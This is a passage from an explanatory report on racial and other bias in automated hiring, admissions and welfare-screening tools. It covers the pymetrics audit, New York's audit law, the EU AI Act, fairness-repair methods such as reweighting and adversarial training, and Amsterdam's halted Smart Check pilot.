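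Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's employees in that job play the games, and used their results as positive examples. The negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study counts anyone above 0.5 as recommended. On average, 58.2% of applications were recommended. Each position received about 2,400 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at an applicant who wasn't recommended.

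The models therefore learned to tell a firm's employees from other people who had played the games. Resembling current employees is a risky stand-in for the ability to do the job. If the firm had mostly hired one sort of person, and such people play the games in a distinctive way, the model would favor similar applicants. The employer could reduce or worsen this bias through its choice of which employees took part. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they couldn't check whether the people the models recommended were better workers.

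The audit compared each group's selection rate with that of the group the model selected at the highest rate. It counted adverse impact where the ratio of the two rates was below 0.8 and the z-score was at least 1.96. It tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
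| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same after Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The 772 positions comfortably passed the four-fifths rule when they were pooled, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same result from pooled data. When each position was tested separately, 136 had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 still did after correction. Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the problem, since only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants).

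Chance can't explain the results for Black applicants. If no model had treated them differently from a fixed comparison group, z would have reached 1.96 against them in about 19 of the 772 positions. Comparing them with the best-performing group each time would raise that number somewhat, but the actual count of 136 is far higher.

The positions where disparities remained statistically significant after correction received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups as often as the group with the highest selection rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

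These failures occurred even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason for the failures is that the people a developer tests a model on can differ from those who later apply for the job.

The study's main weakness is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to estimate race and did not try to. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, since they left out affected people who didn't report their race and positions where too few applicants did. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, because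 applicants and employers with recorded data may not be typical.

Positions with few applicants are also hard to judge. If a model selects 58% of a very large group, its selection rate for a group of 30 must fall to about 40% before z reaches 1.96. The ratio of the two rates is then about 0.7, so a position with 30 Black applicants and a ratio of 0.75 would count as having no adverse impact.

The study also applies American racial categories and an American threshold to applicants from around the world. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, though more than half listed no country. Some of the positions may therefore fall outside Title VII. Even for an American job, adverse impact alone doesn't make a tool illegal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. In their article for Stanford HAI, the researchers go further than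 in the paper, writing that such tools "increase racial bias". The study shows substantial disparities, but it has no data on whom these employers would have chosen without the tool.

### When employers share a vendor

Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. When one employer turned an applicant down, the next therefore often used results from the same games, which could reduce the applicant's usual chance of being judged differently.

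Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four models, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, those shares would have been about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the rejection rates of the positions people applied to, and also found far more blanket rejections than independent decisions would produce.

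Forty-two models served more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers that shared a model would have got the same score from both. But few people applied to two such employers, so most of the effect must come from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Employers with nothing in common still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so none of the candidates were clearly weak, and the experiment doesn't show how often independent employers would all reject the same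 real person.

A simulation gives better evidence that some models would have recommended these applicants. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people with usable results would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so in a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

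The vendor can find this problem because it holds the records for all its clients, whereas an employer auditing its own hiring doesn't see what happened to its applicants elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to such records, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

### New York City's audit law

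New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains. DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023.

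The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity near the top, where an employer with few vacancies would set its cut-off. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the summary to give the number of applicants in each category, which lets readers check whether a gap could be due to chance.

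The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also leaves out age and disability. The rules let some employers rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data. An audit of merged data would have given pymetrics ratios of 0.90 or more for the four groups in the table and missed all 82 positions.

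Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break New York City's AI hiring law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that describes the tool's score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't tell whether such an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

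The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached DCWP.

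DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to enforce more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That advice covers the department's work in general, so it doesn't show that audits of hiring tools have become a priority.

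Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). Employers there have a good reason to test their tools because they are responsible for the results, but the duties Cunningham and Witt describe don't include a published audit.

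### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers far more institutions than New York's law. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. In education, the list includes tools that decide admission, assess students, or detect cheating in exams. It also includes software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits. Many of the tools in earlier sections would therefore qualify as high-risk.

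The company that develops the tool is responsible for most of the testing. It must manage the tool's risks, examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which partly addresses the problem of missing group data. The institution that uses the tool must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. Public bodies must also assess its likely effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

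These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and employment tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime. Unlike New York, the EU doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or require a yearly published audit, so developers will have considerable freedom to choose how to measure bias.

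### Federal policy in the United States

No federal law specifically requires American employers to audit hiring software. Employers tested their tools mainly because unequal results could lead to a disparate-impact case, and the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. On 30 June 2026, three weeks after the Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, the EEOC rescinded two other guidance documents, both nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

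Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion complicates employers' decision about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that tests may find a gap that it can't safely correct by taking race into account, but if it stops testing, it may not learn of a gap until a rejected applicant sues. Former EEOC leaders quoted by Husch Blackwell called the opinion a risk to employers.

Applicants can still sue under both Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has preliminarily allowed a nationwide group of applicants to pursue an age discrimination case over screening software, as Barach describes. Crowell & Moring expects defendants to use the Justice Department's arguments in future cases, so courts will probably have to decide whether disparate-impact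 doctrine is constitutional. In Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the department's opinion misdescribes how disparate-impact cases work and misreads the statute.

Outsiders are also losing a source of data. Since 1966, large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers to the EEOC every year, by job category. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted two to one to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they don't show a tool's selection rates, but investigators could use them to find companies whose workforce differed greatly from the local population. Employers that no longer have to collect the information may also find their own audits harder.

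### Congress asks about admissions

American universities face no equivalent of Local Law 144, and nobody has published a national count of how many use AI to assess applicants. In a letter on 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to examine the practice. The committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, noted that applicants had submitted 9.4 million first-year applications through the Common App in the 2025–26 season, 5% more than a year earlier. Some colleges say AI only supplements human readers, but the letter cites reports that others use it, or are considering using it, to make final decisions.

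The committee wants to know how colleges use AI to choose students and award scholarships, and how common this is. It also asks how colleges check that the results are accurate and "treat applicants impartially", and how well they detect applicants' use of AI. The letter doesn't mention race, sex or any measure of unequal results, so the GAO would have to decide what impartial treatment means and which of the tests in this section could show it. The request doesn't require any college to test its tools.

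## Reducing the bias

A fix works only if it addresses the cause of the bias. Adding records helps when the training data include too few people from a group, but it can't help when the model is trained to predict the wrong thing.

| Fault | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor stand-in for what the institution wants to know | Train on a different target | The better outcome has to be on record |
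| The training data contain too few people from a group | Collect more records | One rule may still suit the larger group best |
| The institution sees outcomes only for people it chose | Check or admit some people at random | It costs money, and some people face checks without cause |
| An input measures one group less well | Add the missing fact, or adjust the input | Someone has to know how far off the input is |
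| Past decisions make the labels unfair to a group | Reweight the records | Nobody knows exactly how unfair the labels are |
| Error rates or selection rates differ between groups | Add a constraint to training, or set a cut-off for each group | Mistakes move to other people, and the law may forbid it |
| The tool doesn't work, or nobody can justify it | Stop using it | The people who take over may be biased too |

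Changing what a model is trained to predict can be very effective, as the health programme showed. But it requires data many institutions lack, whereas a developer can use existing data to reweight records or add fairness constraints to training.

### How reweighting works

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every training record this weight:

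weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top line is the share of records that would combine this group and this outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the actual share. In their example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women:

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
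| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, accepted applicants make up three-fifths of the total weight for each sex. The labels stay the same, but training now penalizes a mistake about an accepted woman twice as heavily as a mistake about an accepted man. The developer needs to know people's sex during training, but the finished model can score new applicants without it.

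The formula assumes that the two groups should have had the same acceptance rate. This is reasonable if the employer turned away women who were as qualified as the men, but wrong if the outcome is something like graduation, which the university recorded correctly, and the groups' rates really differ.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) works out how reweighting affects a logistic regression that has group membership as an input. The weights move each group's scores towards the overall rate. At the imagined university, 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 58% of all applicants would graduate, so reweighting would multiply the odds of graduating by 0.92 for everyone in A and by 1.38 for everyone in B. The score of an applicant from B would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, and that of an applicant from A would fall from 0.51 to 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, the applicant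 from B would gain a place and the applicant from A would lose one.

Because A is larger, the overall rate is closer to A's, so B's scores move further. This helps a small group with a low base rate but can hurt a small group with a high one. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical model in which 13.5% of a small group and 10% of a large group had a condition. Before reweighting, the model missed 30.7% of the cases in the small group, about 10 percentage points less than in the large group. Reweighting cut that gap to 2 points, but three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the small group. The share missed there rose to 36.8%, which is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy and the gap would think it had made the model fairer with no downside.

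When the small group had the lower rate (7%), reweighting cut its false negative rate by 11 percentage points and raised the large group's by only 2. All the simulated labels were correct, but if doctors had failed to diagnose many cases in one group, raising that group's scores might correct the error.

### Changing what training minimises

Ordinary training looks for the lowest average error. A fairness constraint adds a condition, such as that the groups' selection rates may not differ by more than 5 percentage points, and training then looks for the lowest error among the models that meet it. Developers can also use a penalty:

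quantity to minimise = average error + λ × gap between the groups

The number λ sets how much error the developer will accept to reduce the gap. Suppose one version of the university's model has an average error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.19, and another has an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.04. With λ at 0, training picks the first version. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.179 and 0.174, so it picks the second. Someone at the university has to decide whether to set λ above or below about 0.07, where the choice switches.

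A developer can alter the inputs before training. For example, if group B's school marks are typically ten points lower than group A's, software can shift them until both groups have the same distribution of marks and a mark no longer indicates a student's group. This is a good correction if B's schools mark harshly, but if B's students have learned less, it hides a difference that a university may need to know about when it plans its teaching.

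An institution can set a different cut-off for each group without changing the model. The university's tool rejects 25% of the 100 applicants from group B who would graduate, compared with 10% of such applicants from group A. Suppose the university lowers B's cut-off until it admits 33 more people, of whom 15 would graduate. B's false negative rate falls to 10%, the same as A's. But its false positive rate rises from 15% to 33%, and the share of B's admitted students who graduate falls from 83% to 73%.

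Kamiran and Calders treat separate cut-offs for each group as the best way, in theory, to equalise selection rates, because only borderline applicants' outcomes change and the model's predictions were least certain for them anyway. They looked for other methods because this one requires the institution to use each person's group when it makes the decision.

### Four repairs to a model of college success

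Gándara and colleagues tested four methods on their predictions of who would earn a bachelor's degree. These are the results for the random forest, which had wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic graduates than for White ones:

| Method | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much each record counts | Very little |
| Disparate impact remover | Other inputs, so that they reveal less about race | Smaller gaps, especially for Black students |
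| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Training, through a fairness constraint | The largest reduction overall, on all four measures of fairness |
| Meta fair classifier | Training, through a second model that corrects the first | Smaller gaps in error rates, but not in the share predicted to succeed |

None of the methods removed the gaps. They can handle only two groups at a time, so the researchers combined White and Asian students into one group and everyone else into another. The constraint helped Hispanic students more than Black students, a difference that results for the combined groups would have hidden.

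The first three methods lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2%. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is odd because a fairness constraint normally lowers accuracy. A gain that large suggests that the original model was a poor fit or that the two models differed in some other way, so the classifier's smaller gaps may not come from the fairness correction.

Gándara and colleagues infer that the shortage of successful minority students in the training data "is not a key source of bias", because giving these students more weight hardly helped. The test is too weak to support this conclusion, for several reasons.

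Giving records more weight doesn't add information. If a model estimates a dropout rate from 100 students, counting each of them three times leaves the standard error at 4 percentage points, because they are the same 100 students. When the researchers split the data differently, the results varied much more for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, as one would expect if the model had too few records from those groups.

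The weights were also small. For a graduate, the formula reduces to the overall graduation rate divided by the group's rate. Every group's rate was between 56% and 73%, so no graduate's weight can have been more than about 1.3.

The experiment shows that one fixed set of mild weights did little for one kind of model, the random forest. Reweighting worked better with linear models. Exponentiated gradient reduction, the most successful method, also changes the records' weights, but repeatedly during training, in response to the remaining gaps, whereas the reweighting formula sets them once at the start.

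The conclusion could still be right, because Bird and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students in Virginia didn't remove the bias in their models. A better test would be to train the model on samples of increasing size, as Chen and colleagues did, and see whether the errors for Black students were still falling once all the records had been used.

### Adversarial training on applications to Irvine

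Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried to reduce bias in a model of admissions at the University of California, Irvine. They used two sets of real applications to its computer science department, 4,442 from autumn 2021 and 26,243 from 2018 to 2024, with about 140 inputs each. They wanted the model to treat low-income applicants, and those who would be the first in their families to attend college, the same as other applicants.

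Their method trains two models against each other. The first predicts an applicant's result. The second, called the adversary, sees only that prediction and tries to guess whether the applicant has a low income. The first model's training then minimises:

prediction error − λ × the adversary's error

The minus sign rewards the first model when the adversary guesses wrong. The model can make wrong guesses more likely by giving low-income applicants and everyone else a similar spread of scores. After each round of training, the software raises λ if the gap between the groups' selection rates is above the target and lowers it if the gap is below.

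On the smaller set of applications, the impact ratio rose sharply. The ranges cover three versions of the training procedure:

| Impact ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants and others | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| First-generation applicants and others | 0.19 to 0.27 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

The repaired models were right about 75% of the time. The before-and-after comparison covers only fairness, so it doesn't show how the repair affected accuracy. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a proof that exactly equal selection rates force an average error of at least half the difference in base rates. At the imagined university, even a tool that predicted graduation perfectly would have to make the wrong decision for an average of 5% of each group. If it selected 55% of both groups, for example, it would reject 5% of A, who would graduate, and admit 5% of B, who would not.

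On the larger set, accuracy was about 82% and some ratios were above 0.99, but those ratios need checking. One model has a ratio of 0.9925 for low-income applicants, so the two selection rates can differ by at most 0.75 percentage points, but the same table gives a difference of 2.6 points.

The study also shares a weakness with GRADE and St George's. Its model was trained to predict the final score that human readers gave each application, so "accuracy" means agreement with those readers. The study didn't cover race. A fairness constraint that holds on old records can also fail with new applicants, as it did for many of the hiring games that pymetrics had tried to make fair.

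### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried nearly every recommended safeguard at once. Caseworkers there check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass files to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share that found real errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

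The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected a score. Its 15 inputs included applicants' assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged file was worth investigating, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

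The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the city had labels only for people it had already chosen to investigate. It also admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" differently. More than half of the files were labelled "worth investigating", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people.

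### The bias the city found first

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model:

| | Dutch nationality | Other nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
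| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three rows suggest bias against foreigners, but the last row shows that flags were more often correct for them. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

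The standard is easy to defend but doesn't protect all innocent people equally. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others were not worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Files worth investigating counted for more if the applicant was Western and for less if not, and the other files were weighted the opposite way. On the test applications, this made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged almost equal. But men were still worse off than women, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. The gap between the groups' shares of wrong flags, shown in the last row of the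 table, also widened. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. (It ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the files that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

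Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, given how many files in the training data were worth investigating. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but a low one doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that can't fully explain the reversal either, because the city never reweighted by sex, and the reweighted model was still biased against men before the pilot. The people who applied in 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants.

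Some of the change could be due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The z-score would be 1.8, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men and 30.5% of the women, the z-score would be 2.5. A pilot of this size could therefore detect a 22% relative difference only if wrong flags were common.

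In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but the council announcement makes the earlier date more likely. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

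### What the city and its critics concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to test and improve the model. He accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had hoped to spare people needless checks, now says the city won't use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The public register's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better detection among its advantages.

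Before the pilot began, a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 asked it to end the experiment. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that a model corrected for nationality could still mistreat migrant women, or those in certain areas.

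His warning points to a practical limit of reweighting. According to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), the formula needs four weights for one characteristic with two values, and the number doubles with each characteristic added. Correcting for nationality, sex and parenthood together would take 16 weights, and in 3,400 records some combinations would contain very few people.

De Zwart also thinks the city was solving the wrong problem, and asks why it doesn't look for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalls discussing other uses for the money with a colleague, such as hiring more staff to contact people in person. These objections would apply even if the model had been perfectly fair.

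### How reporters checked the model

Outsiders know this because the city cooperated. Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request in January 2023, and the city handed over its code, documents and versions of the model. Data protection law stopped it from sharing records about individual applicants, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals. These covered sex, three age thresholds, Dutch and Western nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood, before and after reweighting. The reporters found the bias against parents this way; the city had not looked for it.

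The reporters had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the totals largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) reports that the Dutch standards body NEN has published a practical guideline that public bodies in the Netherlands can use to assess whether a profiling algorithm is fair. TNO, a research organisation, helped write the guideline.

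### Legal limits on repairs

Most of these repairs use group membership at some stage, and the law treats them differently depending on the stage. In the 2023 case against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, the US Supreme Court held that universities must treat applicants as individuals and not on the basis of race. Setting a lower cut-off for one racial group or adding points for race is therefore almost certainly unlawful at any university that takes federal money.

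Reweighting by race is harder to classify. The finished model can apply the same formula to everyone without using anyone's race, but its developer chose the weights to change how many people of each race it selects. Supporters of reweighting can cite *Ricci*, which allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Opponents can reply that the purpose is still racial. A university takes much less legal risk if it uses race only to measure the results. Correcting for low income, as the Irvine researchers did, is also much less risky, because federal discrimination law doesn't cover income.

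The 1991 amendments to Title VII also explicitly forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers can still look for a better outcome for the model to predict or a more job-related input, which often addresses the cause of the bias more directly.

In the European Union, the first obstacle is getting the data. The AI Act lets developers process sensitive data to correct bias only if they show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other organisations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A city that builds its own tool, as Amsterdam did, counts as a developer. Nationality and sex do not count as sensitive data, so a city can test for bias based on either under ordinary data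 protection rules.

An institution that is allowed to process ethnicity data to correct a model still may not use ethnicity to decide cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would be direct discrimination under the Racial Equality Directive. The directive lets member states adopt positive action to make up for disadvantages, but the institution's cut-offs would have to fit within that exception. Changing the training data is easier to defend because the same rule then applies to everyone.

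### Is a flawed tool fairer than people?

Amsterdam's decision to stop the Smart Check pilot didn't end discrimination in its welfare checks. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others, the same groups that the model treated worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

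A city can measure a model's bias on thousands of files, change the model and test it again, which is much harder to do with dozens of caseworkers. But a model also applies the same mistake to everybody, as the program at St George's did. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, fears that officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that errors will be harder to challenge. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of benefit recipients, agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group has always said so, but she doesn't think that justifies adding a second process that also discriminates.

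The pilot was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same files. According to Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed each application at the same time.

In a proper comparison, the model and the caseworkers would screen the same applications without seeing each other's choices. Investigators would then examine every file that either had flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing who had flagged what. Without the random sample, nobody would learn about errors that both had missed. If the model is only meant to advise, the test should also include caseworkers who can see its advice, since they may follow it too readily or ignore it.

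The city would need about 2,000 applicants of each sex, more than twice as many people as the pilot included, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongly flagging 15% of men and 18.3% of women. It might need even more applicants to show that the model's gap was smaller than the caseworkers'.

The city would also have to compare how much harm each process does, as well as how evenly it spreads that harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 30 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women, while a model wrongly flags 58 men and 60 women from the same groups. The model's errors are spread more evenly, but both sexes are worse off. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, so equal shares of wrong flags would not have been enough to justify it. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
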